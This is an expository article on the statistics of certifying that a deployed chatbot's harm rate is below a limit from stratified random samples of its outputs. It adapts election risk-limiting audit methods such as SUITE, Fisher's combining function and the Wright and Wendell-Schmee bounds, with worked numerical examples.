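# Certifying a low harm rate from stratified samples of deployed AI outputs

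## What a stratified audit of deployed outputs claims

A stratified audit of a deployed AI system checks answers the system has already given to users. The auditor divides the answers into groups, draws a random sample from each, judges which sampled answers are harmful, and tries to show from the counts that harmful answers make up less than a stated share of the total. Most safety testing happens before release, on prompts that testers wrote themselves or picked for their difficulty, so it is a poor guide to how often a fault will occur in ordinary use. Even careful forecasts can be wrong. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, regenerated the replies with newer OpenAI models, and used the results to predict how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur. For GPT-5.4, they predicted a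 rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for a fault known as calculator hacking, but the rate in use was 35.2 per 100,000. Sampling the answers users actually received avoids this kind of error, but it can only be done after users have received them.

### The terms of the claim

Suppose a chatbot gave ten million answers last month across four language markets, A, B, C and D, which account for 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of its traffic. An auditor wants to show that the share of harmful answers was below a limit, r, of 0.1%, or ten thousand answers.

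Each answer is one output. A violation is an output that the audit's written definition counts as harmful, and the harm rate is the share of all outputs in the audited period that are violations. The definition has to be in writing because the result can depend on it. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for American courts. The news organisation ProPublica found it unfair to Black defendants and its developer found it fair, because they used different definitions of fairness. They add that much work on AI safety assumes that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it", which leaves a second reviewer with no standard for checking the first reviewer's judgments.

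Each market is a stratum, one of the non-overlapping groups into which the auditor divides the outputs before sampling. Stratum s has a traffic share w_s, which the auditor knows, and a violation rate π_s, which nobody knows. The harm rate is the traffic-weighted sum of the stratum rates:

harm rate = 0.60 π_A + 0.25 π_B + 0.10 π_C + 0.05 π_D

The sampling frame is the list from which the auditor draws the sample, here the logs of the four markets. It seldom covers all outputs. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business customers, programmers' traffic, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to the use of their data, and they note that their rates best describe the remaining outputs. An outside researcher who can only prompt the chatbot has no sampling frame, so this kind of audit needs the company's cooperation or a legal right to its logs.

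### The hypothesis to reject

The auditor tries to reject the hypothesis that the harm rate is r or more. To do this, the auditor computes a p-value from the data, a number that, if the hypothesis is true, falls at or below any level α with probability at most α. The auditor fixes α in advance, commonly at 5%, and certifies that the harm rate is below r only if the p-value is α or less. With α at 5%, a chatbot whose harm rate is r or more has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being certified. This is the procedure's error rate, not the probability that a particular certified chatbot has a harm rate of r or more, which also depends on how many such chatbots are audited.

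Election auditors place the burden of proof in the same way. In *Sharper p-Values For Stratified Election Audits*, Higgins, Rivest and Stark describe the risk-limiting audit, which checks machine-counted votes against the paper ballots, as a test of the hypothesis that the machines' outcome is wrong. Rejecting that hypothesis means concluding that the outcome is right. If the chatbot's auditor instead tried to reject "the harm rate is below r", ten clean outputs would give no grounds for rejecting it, and the chatbot would pass because so few outputs had been checked.

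Because of this choice, a failed audit establishes very little. An auditor who reads 500 outputs and finds no violations gets a p-value of 0.61, which is too high to certify a low harm rate. When an election audit fails, a full hand count settles the result. Nobody is going to read ten million chatbot answers, so the question of whether the harm rate is low enough stays open until someone draws a larger sample.

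The outputs must also be drawn at random. Testers often look for weak spots instead, choosing each case based on the last result and stopping after 10 to 50 cases. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a search can establish, using two opposed hypotheses. The first is that every sufficiently large subgroup of inputs meets a minimum standard, and the second is that the auditor's search will eventually find one that does not. Rejecting the second hypothesis shows only that the system passed this particular search, unless the search would eventually find a failing subgroup wherever one existed. Rejecting either hypothesis does not give the harm rate, which is an average, because the testers deliberately looked for hard cases.

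### One log, one sample

Suppose for the moment that the chatbot keeps a single log. If a share π of its outputs are violations, one output drawn at random is clean with probability 1−π, and n of them are all clean with probability (1−π)^n. The hypothesis allows any π from r upwards, but a clean sample is likeliest when π is exactly r. With no violations in n outputs, therefore, the p-value is (1−r)^n. (Drawing without replacement makes the true chance slightly smaller, so the formula errs on the safe side.)

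Setting the p-value equal to α and solving for n gives

n = ln α / ln(1−r)

Because ln(1−r) is very close to −r for small r, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, the auditor needs about 3/r clean outputs for 95% confidence. The exact number is 299 for r = 1%, 2,995 for r = 0.1%, and 29,956 for r = 0.01%. For 99% confidence at r = 0.1%, it is 4,603. The number barely depends on the size of the log, so auditing a chatbot with ten billion outputs a month at r = 0.1% and 95% confidence still takes 2,995.

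These are the smallest samples that can suffice, because they assume the auditor finds no violations. A single violation among 2,995 outputs raises the p-value to 0.20, and an auditor who planned to tolerate one would have to read about 4,740 outputs. Even a chatbot with a true harm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would usually fail the audit, because it has only a 22% chance of producing 2,995 outputs without a violation.

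How low r should be is a policy question, but the OpenAI figures give a sense of scale. Certifying that calculator hacking is rarer than the 35.2 per 100,000 found for GPT-5.4 would take about 8,500 clean outputs. Williams and colleagues also tested in advance whether any new kind of misbehaviour would appear at a rate of roughly 0.003% or more. Certifying a rate below that would take about 100,000 clean outputs, which is a lot for people to read; the OpenAI team used a model to label outputs.

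### Why auditors stratify

The four markets may well have separate logs, held on different servers under different laws. If the law in market C required the company to delete chats after two weeks, the auditor would have to sample there twice a month, but could sample the other markets once, at the end of the month. Reviewers who read the language of market D may not read that of market A. The company or a regulator may also want a separate figure for each market.

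Election audits offer well-documented parallels. Spertus, Sridhar and Stark (2024), in *Sequential Stratified Inference for the Mean*, note that California requires its counties to audit independently, and that stratifying can reduce the total sample when the strata differ from one another. Colorado had reason to stratify because its counties used different voting machines. Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)*, found that counties with about 98% of the voters had machines that let auditors check how each ballot was read, while the remaining counties did not. Treating the state as one population would have required every county to use the cruder and more laborious check.

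*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) lists language, safety category and deployment context among the possible strata for AI models. Hait thinks separate results for each stratum are worth the effort when someone will report them individually, or reweight them later because the mix of traffic may change. One sample drawn from all traffic would be enough to estimate the overall figure alone.

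### Many splits, one harm rate

Suppose the auditor wants a figure for each of four markets, draws 750 outputs from each, 3,000 in all, and finds no violation. If the overall harm rate is 0.1%, the probability of this result depends on how the violations are distributed across the markets, which was not true of the single log.

| Location of the violations | Rate in A | Rate in B | Rate in C | Rate in D | Chance of 3,000 clean outputs |
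|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| All in A | 0.167% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28.6% |
| All in B | 0 | 0.4% | 0 | 0 | 4.9% |
| All in C | 0 | 0 | 1.0% | 0 | 0.05% |
| All in D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0% | under 0.0001% |

The harm rate is exactly 0.1% in every row. An auditor who forgot about the strata and put n = 3,000 into the earlier formula would get a p-value just under 0.05 and issue the certificate. But if all the violations were in market A, that auditor would certify a chatbot at the limit 29% of the time, nearly six times the stated error rate, because market A carries 60% of the traffic but supplied only a quarter of the sample. The last row also shows that nearly one answer in fifty could be harmful in market D while the chatbot as a whole stayed under its limit, so the certificate doesn't guarantee a low harm rate in every market.

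Proportional sampling, which gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of traffic, almost removes the problem in this example. With 1,800, 750, 300 and 150 outputs, the chance of a clean sample is between 4.8 and 5.0% in all five cases. But market D gets only 150 outputs, and if all of them are clean, the auditor can rule out only harm rates of about 2% and above in that market. An auditor who has promised a useful figure for D will want a larger sample from it.

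The stratum rates are nuisance parameters, which Ottoboni and colleagues define as properties of the population that are not of direct interest but affect the probability distribution of the data. Here the auditor wants only the weighted sum of the four rates, but can't compute a p-value without specifying a value for each. Many combinations are possible, since ten thousand violations can be divided among four markets in about 167 billion ways.

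An auditor can certify that the harm rate is below r by rejecting every split of violations, meaning every set of stratum rates whose weighted sum equals r. If the true harm rate is r or more, at least one split has no stratum rate above the true rate for that stratum. Rejecting every split therefore rejects the hypothesis that the harm rate is r or more. Running many tests doesn't inflate the error rate, because a false certificate requires rejecting that true split, which happens with probability at most α. In practice, the auditor combines the evidence from the strata into a p-value for each split and certifies only if the largest is at most α.

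### Where the idea comes from

This is a problem in finite-population inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the total or average of a fixed list of items. Spertus and colleagues trace the textbook treatment to Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work. Textbooks generally advise weighting the stratum averages and treating the result as approximately normal. This works badly when nearly all the values are alike and a few are very different, as in violation data. If the sample contains no violations, the estimated standard error is zero and the textbook interval has zero width.

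Wright (1991) avoided the approximation by computing a separate bound for each stratum, widening each bound to account for the number of strata, and adding them up. Wendell and Schmee (1996) improved on this by maximising a p-value over the stratum rates, but their method becomes unworkable with many strata. Financial auditors and the US officials who recover overpayments from Medicare providers have similarly lopsided data and often stratify.

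Election auditors have developed this approach furthest. A better search for the worst case can strengthen a result without new observations. For example, in Minnesota's 2006 Senate race, officials hand-counted 202 precincts across 87 counties, and earlier work put the p-value for a wrong outcome at no more than 0.042. Higgins and colleagues solved the maximisation exactly and lowered that bound to 0.016. Ottoboni and colleagues then generalised the method to allow a different test in each stratum.

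### The demand for a number, and current practice

Regulators have so far asked AI companies for evidence of safety without saying how much harm is too much. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) criticize the EU AI Act, the risk framework of the American standards institute NIST and the Council of Europe's convention on AI for this, and propose a two-step remedy. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability δ and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer then computes a statistical upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if the bound is at most δ. The proposal is modeled on aviation standards, under which a critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour.

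Their δ corresponds to r, and separating the two stages suits a stratified audit, since no statistical method can choose the limit. The rest of the scheme fits less well. Their certificate is issued before deployment and covers small disturbances of the input, such as glare on a car's camera. It also assumes that certain confidence scores follow a normal distribution. Levy and Perl concede that the scores often do not when language models face typing errors, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. The aviation figure does not carry over either, because it requires too many samples. By the zero-violation formula, 99% confidence in a rate below 10⁻⁹ takes 4.6 billion clean outputs. Hoeffding's inequality, the general-purpose bound they use, would in its standard form need over 10¹⁸ samples.

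Levy and Perl also divide δ into a budget for each failure mode, weighted by how often the system encounters that mode. For the chatbot, that would mean choosing one split in advance and requiring each market to stay within its share, which is stricter than limiting only the total.

European law already requires audits of one large chatbot. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT had joined the services with the heaviest duties under the act, and gave it until January 2027 to comply. For ChatGPT's search function, those duties include independent audits and data access, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). Under the audit rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, providers are expected to allow enough time to complete an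 audit at least once a year. An auditor with that access could draw the samples described here, but the Commission names duties such as assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and no numerical limit on harmful outputs.

As of December 2026, no published audit of AI outputs appears to use the maximum combined p-value. Two recent papers describe designs that draw a separate random sample from each stratum, as that method would require. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) divides a fixed set of model outputs into strata by the model's reported confidence and weights the stratum results to estimate accuracy. *CleanScore* (2026), on auditing benchmarks, recommends strata by subject and difficulty and bounds the error of the weighted total with Hoeffding's inequality.

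## The case for maximising the combined p-value

SUITE, the procedure that Ottoboni and colleagues designed for Colorado's elections, is the fullest statement of the method. It lets an auditor use whatever test suits each stratum, without guessing where the violations are, and its error guarantee holds at any sample size. However, it needs more clean outputs than a single sample of all traffic would, and the difference grows with the number of strata.

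### From one split to every split

Colorado wanted to audit statewide contests, but in some counties the machines did not let auditors check how each ballot was read. Auditors there could only draw ballots at random and count the votes on them, a method known as ballot polling. Earlier in 2018, the same four researchers had proposed a simpler plan in *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues, 2018). It divided the tolerable error in advance between these counties and the rest, then tested each group against its own share. If the reported winner really lost, the error in at least one group must exceed that group's share, so the reported outcome stands if both groups pass.

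The drawback is that someone has to choose the allotment. Suppose the chatbot's auditor allows each of the four markets a violation rate of 0.1%. Each market then needs 2,995 clean outputs, or 11,980 in all. A rate of 0.5% in market D would probably make the audit fail, even though D has only 5% of the traffic and its violations would therefore use up a quarter of the overall limit.

SUITE needs no allotment. The hypothesis that the harm rate is r or more is true if some split of violations assigns every market a rate no higher than its true rate. Each split is an intersection of claims that market A's rate is at least π_A, market B's is at least π_B, and so on. The hypothesis is the union of these intersections, so the auditor can reject it only by rejecting every intersection. Spertus and colleagues call this a union-of-intersections test.

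The probability of wrongly certifying is at most α because certification requires rejecting every intersection. Whenever the harm rate is r or more, at least one intersection is true, and a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. Scaling down the true rates until their weighted sum equals r gives a true intersection. For example, if the chatbot's harm rate is 0.15% and the limit is 0.1%, multiplying every market's rate by two-thirds gives a weighted sum of exactly 0.1%, and no market's scaled rate exceeds its true rate.

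Ottoboni and colleagues use the same scaling in a footnote to prove the result for elections, but their proof has a gap. If the error in one group of counties hurt the winner, it is negative, and shrinking it toward zero raises it. Subtracting the excess from the strata in equal parts instead fixes the proof. Violation counts are never negative, so the scaling always works in an AI audit.

### From votes to violations

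SUITE tests overstatement, meaning error that made the winner's margin look larger than it was. The outcome is wrong if the total overstatement is at least as large as the reported margin. Each part of the election problem has a counterpart in auditing a chatbot.

| Election audit | Audit of AI outputs |
|---|---|
| Ballots cast in stratum s | Outputs in stratum s |
| Overstatement in stratum s, in votes | Number of violations in stratum s |
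| Reported margin, in votes | r times the number of outputs |
| Stratum's share of the outcome-changing error, λ_s | w_s π_s / r |
| Risk limit | α |

For the chatbot with ten million outputs, ten thousand violations take the place of the margin. If the violations are evenly spread, λ for market A is 0.6.

Auditing AI outputs is simpler than auditing ballots in one respect, because the auditor only has to count violations. A misread ballot can overstate the margin by one or two votes, and errors in the other direction cancel it. An AI output either is a violation or isn't, and an excellent answer in one market doesn't cancel a violation in another.

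### A test for each stratum

For each split, the auditor needs a p-value from every stratum. The natural one for harm is the probability of finding as few violations as the auditor found, or fewer, if the stratum's rate were π_s:

p_s(π_s) = Σ C(n_s, y) π_s^y (1 − π_s)^(n_s − y), summed over y from 0 to y_s

Here C(n_s, y) is the number of ways to choose y outputs from n_s. When the sample contains no harmful outputs, the sum reduces to (1 − π_s)^n_s.

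The argument in the previous part requires only that each stratum's p-value be valid, so different strata can use different tests. In a small market, where the sample is a noticeable share of the log, the auditor can use the exact probabilities for drawing without replacement and keep the binomial formula elsewhere. Ottoboni and colleagues also require the p-value to move in only one direction as the hypothesised error grows, which makes the search easier. For harm, the p-value falls as the hypothesised rate rises, because a small count becomes less likely. The auditor can therefore ignore splits that put the harm rate above r, since they have lower p-values than splits that put it exactly at r.

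Colorado needed this freedom to keep the efficient check in the counties that allowed it. Ottoboni and colleagues simulated a contest with 110,000 ballots, 9.1% of them from counties limited to ballot polling, and a margin of 1.8% of all ballots. They drew 700 ballots from the first group and 500 from the second. These samples were enough to confirm the outcome at a 10% risk limit in 94% of 10,000 runs; in the rest, the audit would have had to expand. Ballot polling across the whole contest would have taken about 14,000 ballots. If every county had allowed the efficient check, 263 ballots without an error would have been enough.

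In a second simulated contest, with two million ballots and a margin of about 20%, samples of 43 and 15 ballots confirmed the outcome at 5% risk in all 10,000 runs. In another test, the reported margin was just over 1%, but the candidates had actually tied. After 1,500 ballots, the maximum combined p-value was above 25%, so the audit could not stop.

The runs that confirmed an outcome assumed the reported results were correct, so they measure how much work it takes to confirm a correct result. The proof establishes the limit on false certificates. Much of the saving came from comparing each sampled ballot with a machine's reading of it. An AI audit could do the same only if something, such as a classifier, had already labelled every output in the log.

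SUITE has since been tried on real ballots. Ottoboni (2019), in *Classical Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests with Applications in Social Good*, describes pilot audits in Michigan, where some jurisdictions could match machine records to postal ballots but not to Election Day ballots. In the Kalamazoo pilot, the measured risk was 3.7%, according to Stark. Spertus and Stark (2022), in *Sweeter than SUITE*, kept the search over splits but used different, sequential tests within it. On the same Kalamazoo data, this cut the measured risk more than tenfold. An unimpressive result may therefore reflect the choice of tests as much as the search over splits.

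### Fisher's combining function

The auditor must combine the S p-values for a given split into one. Their product, q, is small when the evidence against the split is strong. But q is not generally a valid p-value, because multiplying several numbers between 0 and 1 often gives a small result even when the split is true. The auditor therefore has to work out how often a product as small as q would occur by chance.

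Suppose the split is true and each stratum's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The negative logarithm of such a number has an exponential distribution with mean 1, the distribution of the wait for the next event when events arrive at random at an average rate of one per minute. Adding S of these gives the wait for the S-th event. That wait lasts at least x minutes if no more than S−1 events arrive in the first x minutes, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability of that. Putting x = −ln q gives

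combined p-value = q Σ (−ln q)^k / k!, summed over k from 0 to S−1

This is Fisher's combining function in another form. Fisher doubled the sum of the negative logarithms to compare it with a chi-square distribution with 2S degrees of freedom, and the two calculations give identical results. The combined p-value is q with one stratum and q(1 − ln q) with two.

The calculation assumes that the samples from different strata are independent. Ottoboni and colleagues note that if the tests were correlated, the auditor would have to calibrate the combining function by simulation. The auditor must also fix the sample sizes in advance, unless the stratum tests allow for repeated looks at the data. P-values from counts can take only certain values, which tends to make Fisher's statistic smaller than the chi-square distribution implies, so the error rate stays at or below α.

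P-values can also be combined with functions other than Fisher's. Heard and Rubin-Delanchy (2017), in *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values*, observe that the methods have quite different statistical properties and that the choice among them often looks arbitrary. Ottoboni and colleagues mention two alternatives, both of which perform worse than Fisher's when violations are rare.

Liptak's function converts each p-value into a score from the normal distribution and adds the scores. The split that puts every violation in market A sets the rate in B, C and D to zero, where the p-value is exactly 1 and Liptak's score is minus infinity. The sum is minus infinity however many clean outputs the auditor has drawn from A, so the audit can never certify anything. Fisher's function avoids this problem because a p-value of 1 simply adds nothing to the evidence.

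Tippett's function can certify a low harm rate, but it uses only the smallest p-value and so ignores the evidence from every other stratum. With four markets, proportional sampling, no violations and a limit of 0.1%, an auditor would need about 17,400 outputs using Tippett's function, compared with about 7,750 using Fisher's.

### The search for the worst split

The remaining task is to find the split with the largest combined p-value. Any audit of realistic size has too many splits to try them all. In a chapter of teaching notes, *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples*, Stark counts about 6.3 × 10¹⁶ splits for ten strata of 400 items each and 300 violations in all. The count uses the stars and bars argument, which a companion chapter, *Tests and Confidence Sets when there are Nuisance Parameters*, explains. The 300 violations are stars in a row, and nine bars divide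 them into ten groups. Each choice of nine positions from 309 for the bars gives one split.

Stark's solution is a greedy algorithm, one that takes the best available step each time and never goes back. Applied to harm, it works as follows:

1. Start with no violations in any stratum, so that every p-value is 1.
2. For each stratum, work out how much one more violation would lower the logarithm of its p-value.
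3. Add the violation to the stratum where the drop is smallest.
4. Repeat until the total reaches the number that the limit allows, and apply Fisher's function to the result.

If the auditor found y_s violations in stratum s, the first y_s violations assigned to that stratum do not lower its p-value, because a stratum with only y_s violations could not have produced a sample with more than y_s.

The greedy algorithm finds the split with the smallest total drop in the log p-values, although greedy algorithms often fail on other problems because a good first step can lead to bad ones later. It works here because the logarithm of each stratum's p-value is concave in the number of violations, so each added violation lowers it by at least as much as the one before. Suppose we list every possible drop in every stratum. No split with 300 violations can have a smaller total drop than the sum of the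 300 smallest drops on the list. Because the drops within a stratum never shrink, we can choose those 300 without including a stratum's fifth drop unless we also include its first four, so they correspond to an actual split.

For the chatbot, the greedy algorithm takes ten thousand steps instead of searching 167 billion splits. Adding strata hardly slows it down. Stark's code compares the algorithm's answers with a full enumeration on small populations, and the two agree. He also tried an exhaustive search using Wendell and Schmee's earlier test on four strata of 100 items. That search ran for a week without finishing, while the greedy algorithm took less than a second.

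SUITE's own search assumes less about the tests but handles only two strata as written. As violations move from one stratum to the other, one p-value rises and the other falls. The auditor can therefore divide the range of splits into short intervals and, for each interval, take the larger of each stratum's two endpoint p-values. Applying Fisher's function to those two values gives an upper bound on the combined p-value for every split in the interval. If the bound is at most α on every interval, the auditor can certify without locating the maximum exactly. The researchers' open-source code includes this search.

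### The continuous version

When the logs are large, the auditor can treat the stratum rates as continuous and use calculus. The problem is to maximise

Σ ln p_s(π_s), subject to Σ w_s π_s = r and every π_s between 0 and 1

At the maximum, moving a few violations from one stratum to another must not raise the sum. The rate at which ln p_s falls, divided by the traffic share w_s, must therefore equal the same number μ, the Lagrange multiplier, in every stratum to which the worst split assigns violations. In strata to which it assigns none, that quotient must be at least μ. Because the sum is concave, any split that meets these conditions is the worst one.

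Stark's chapter proves that a single binomial probability has a concave logarithm. The p-value used here is a sum of such probabilities, and sums do not always have this property. This one does, because it equals the upper tail of a beta distribution, whose density has a concave logarithm.

The condition becomes very simple if all the samples are clean. Then ln p_s is n_s ln(1 − π_s), and the condition is

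n_s / (w_s(1 − π_s)) = μ

Under proportional sampling, n_s/w_s equals n in every stratum, so the worst split has the same violation rate, π_s = r, in each one. The product of the p-values is then q = (1 − r)^n, the same as for a single log.

If the sampling is not proportional and r is small, 1 − π_s is too close to 1 to offset the differences in n_s/w_s. The worst split then puts the violations in the stratum sampled least relative to its traffic. With 750 outputs from each market, n_s/w_s is 1,250 in A, 3,000 in B, 7,500 in C and 15,000 in D. All the violations therefore go to A, and q is 28.6%, the chance of a clean sample already calculated for that split.

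### A case worked by hand

One of Stark's examples, small enough to check with a calculator, has two strata, one of 200 items and one of 100. The auditor draws 50 items from the first and 25 from the second, finds no violations, and wants to show that the 300 items contain fewer than 15 violations, a limit of 5%.

The auditor did not draw 150 of the 200 items in the first stratum. If the stratum contains one violation, the chance that the sample missed it is 150/200. If there is a second violation, the chance that the sample missed it, given that it missed the first, is 149/199, and so on. Each added violation multiplies the stratum's p-value by the next factor in its column.

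| Violation added | Factor, stratum of 200 | Factor, stratum of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.7500 | 0.7500 |
| 2nd | 0.7487 | 0.7475 |
| 3rd | 0.7475 | 0.7449 |
| 4th | 0.7462 | 0.7423 |
| 5th | 0.7449 | 0.7396 |
| 6th | 0.7436 | 0.7368 |
| 10th | 0.7382 | 0.7253 |
| 11th | 0.7368 | 0.7222 |

The smallest drop in the logarithm corresponds to the largest factor, so the algorithm takes the 15 largest factors from the two columns. Ten come from the first and five from the second. The p-values are 0.0521 for the first stratum and 0.2292 for the second, and their product is q = 0.0119. The combined p-value is

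0.0119 × (1 − ln 0.0119) = 0.0119 × 5.43 = 0.065

This is above 5%, so the auditor can't certify. How the violations are split between the strata matters little here because the sampling is proportional. Putting all 15 in the larger stratum would give a p-value of 0.061. Repeating the calculation for other totals gives an upper bound on the number of violations, which is the largest total the test doesn't reject. Stark's code gives a bound of 16 at 95% confidence.

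The result looks harsh, since the chance of drawing two clean samples under the worst split is 0.0119. Fisher's function gives a larger figure because it allows for other pairs of p-values whose product would be as small. Continuous p-values would have many such pairs, but here there are none, because a clean sample already gives the lowest p-value each stratum can produce. The chi-square comparison therefore overstates the probability by a factor of more than five. Wendell and Schmee's test, which ranks samples by their estimated harm rate, gives 0.0119 on the same data.

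The bound was similarly conservative in a simulation in *Inference about binary populations from stratified samples*. Stark drew 1,000 stratified samples from a population of 10,000 items with 700 violations, most of them in the smallest and most lightly sampled stratum, and computed a 95% upper bound from each. The bound was at or above the true number of violations in 99.9% of the runs, more than the required 95%.

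The textbook approximation can also err in the other direction. Spertus and colleagues give an example with two equal strata in which 1% of the values are zero and the rest all equal the same number just above one half, so the mean is exactly one half. A test based on Student's t-distribution should reject this true mean no more than 5% of the time. But if the auditor draws 50 values from each stratum, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 is zero, in which case the estimated variance is zero and the test rejects. Fisher's function doesn't produce false certificates of this kind, though it wastes some of the auditor's evidence.

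### What several clean samples are worth

The zero-violation formula shows how large the waste becomes with more strata. Under proportional sampling, −ln q is −n ln(1 − r), which is very close to nr when r is small. The maximum combined p-value is then approximately

e^(−nr) Σ (nr)^k / k!, summed over k from 0 to S−1

This is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean nr is S−1 or less, which closely approximates the p-value from one unstratified sample of n outputs in which the auditor found S−1 violations. An auditor who finds no violations in any of S strata can therefore certify about the same harm rate as one who finds S−1 violations in a single sample of the same total size.

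For the chatbot, 3,000 clean outputs from a single log gave a p-value just under 0.05. If the auditor draws the same number in proportion from the four markets and finds no violations, the maximum combined p-value is 0.65. A single sample of 3,000 would give roughly the same p-value if it contained three violations, the number expected when the harm rate is at the limit. If the auditor instead draws 750 outputs from each market, the maximum rises to 0.96. With proportional sampling, a certificate at α = 5% requires about 7,750 clean outputs for four markets and about 15,700 for ten. Lindeman and colleagues therefore advised using as few strata as possible.

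Drawing more outputs from a small market does not reduce these totals. When every sample is clean and r is small, the result depends almost entirely on the stratum with the lowest n_s/w_s, and with four markets that ratio must reach about 7,750. The auditor therefore needs about 4,650 outputs from A, however many are drawn from D. Additional outputs from D improve the figure for D itself but have almost no effect on the overall certificate. A market with no sample at all blocks the certificate if its traffic share is at least r (0.1% in this example), because every violation could be there.

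## The case for other exact bounds

Two older methods also keep their error guarantee at any sample size. Wright's method adds up separate bounds for the strata. It is the simplest exact method and gives a figure for every market, but it usually needs the largest sample. Wendell and Schmee's test keeps the search over splits but drops Fisher's function. It gives the lowest bound in most low-harm audits, but the calculation is generally too slow with more than about three strata.

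### Adding up the stratum bounds

Wright's 1991 book *Exact confidence bounds when sampling from small finite universes* tabulates exact bounds and extends them to stratified sampling. For a stratified sample, the auditor first picks a confidence level for each stratum high enough that all S bounds hold together with probability 1−α. If the samples are independent, that level is (1−α)^(1/S), known as Šidák's adjustment. For four markets and α = 5%, it is 98.73%.

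The auditor then finds the highest violation rate in each market that the market's sample does not rule out at that level. For a clean sample, this is the rate u_s at which a clean sample would have a probability of 1.27%:

u_s = 1 − 0.0127^(1/n_s), or about 4.36/n_s

Finally, the auditor multiplies each stratum's bound by that stratum's share of traffic, adds the results, and certifies if the total is below r. Here is the calculation for 3,000 clean outputs drawn in proportion to traffic.

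| Market | Clean outputs | Upper bound on the market's rate | Traffic share | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,800 | 0.24% | 60% | 0.145% |
| B | 750 | 0.58% | 25% | 0.145% |
| C | 300 | 1.44% | 10% | 0.144% |
| D | 150 | 2.87% | 5% | 0.143% |
| All | 3,000 | | 100% | 0.58% |

The whole calculation fits in a spreadsheet, and a regulator can check it by hand. It also gives a bound for each of the four markets, and these hold jointly with the overall bound at 95% confidence. An auditor who used Fisher's function for the total would have to set aside part of α to make statements about single markets. If traffic later shifts toward C and D but each market's violation rate stays the same, the auditor can reweight the bounds without drawing a new sample.

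The method is also valid when the samples depend on one another in any way, provided each market gets an error allowance of α/S (the Bonferroni adjustment). With four markets, this adjustment raises 4.36 to 4.38, which lengthens the audit by less than half a percent.

### What the addition costs

An unstratified sample of 3,000 clean outputs would give a bound of 0.10%, so Wright's 0.58% is nearly six times as high. Part of the excess is because the method bounds four quantities when the certificate requires only one. Bounding all four requires a stricter confidence level for each, which raises the numerator of each bound from 3.00 to 4.36.

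The remaining factor of four comes from adding the bounds, which assumes that every market is at its limit at the same time. If all four were, the chance of drawing four clean samples would be 0.0127⁴, or about 1 in 38 million, so a 5% test doesn't need to allow for that case.

Li, Spertus and Stark (2025), in *Exact and Conservative Inference for the Average Treatment Effect in Stratified Experiments*, point out that combining Šidák-adjusted stratum intervals is equivalent to using Tippett's combining function. Wright's method therefore also amounts to maximizing a combined p-value, and with four markets it needs the same 17,400 clean outputs. With ten markets of equal size it would need about 52,700, compared with 15,700 for Fisher's function.

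The auditor can recover a little of this by choosing different sample sizes. The total is roughly 4.36 times the sum of w_s/n_s, which is smallest when the sample sizes are proportional to the square roots of the traffic shares. For the chatbot, those sizes are about 1,281, 827, 523 and 370 outputs, and they lower the bound from 0.58% to 0.48%.

Some practitioners shrink the sum instead. *A Comprehensive Dataset of Factory Farms in California* estimates the share of images that show a facility, from strata in which that share is very low and often zero in the sample. It adds up weighted stratum intervals and then multiplies the distance between the estimate and the total bound by

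R = √(Σ w_s²/n_s) / Σ (w_s/√n_s)

R is the total error when the strata's errors are combined the way standard errors are, divided by the total when they are added. For the chatbot's proportional samples, R is 0.55, and a one-sided 95% version of the bound would be about 0.22%. The correction is sensible, but the argument that guarantees Wright's bound no longer applies to the corrected result.

### Ranking samples by the estimated harm rate

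Wendell and Schmee start from the usual estimate of the harm rate, the sum of w_s y_s/n_s. For each split of violations, their p-value is the probability of drawing samples whose estimate is no higher than the observed one. The auditor again finds the largest p-value over all splits. Each p-value is computed from all four samples jointly, so the auditor doesn't need to combine separate p-values or use a chi-square comparison.

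In their lead example, two strata hold 100 items each. The auditor draws 60 items from the first and 40 from the second, finds one violation in each sample, and tests whether the 200 items could contain 10 violations. A violation in the first sample stands for 100/60 = 1.67 items and one in the second for 2.5, so the estimate is 4.17 violations. Only five results give an estimate that low:

| Violations in the first sample | Violations in the second sample | Estimated total |
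|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.17 |

The worst split puts two violations in the first stratum and eight in the second, which gives the five results a total probability of 0.067. For the same split, the separate stratum p-values are 0.642 and 0.097. Their product is 0.062, close to Wendell and Schmee's 0.067, but the chi-square comparison raises it to 0.235.

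Wendell and Schmee's bound belongs to a family called Buehler limits, after a 1957 paper on the product of two binomial parameters. The auditor ranks all possible samples by some statistic and, for each sample, reports the most extreme parameter value that the tail probability does not rule out. Zhaohui Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, restates the proof that this is the tightest valid limit for the chosen ranking. In an audit, Wendell and Schmee's bound is therefore the lowest valid upper bound among those that depend only on the estimated harm rate and never fall as that estimate rises.

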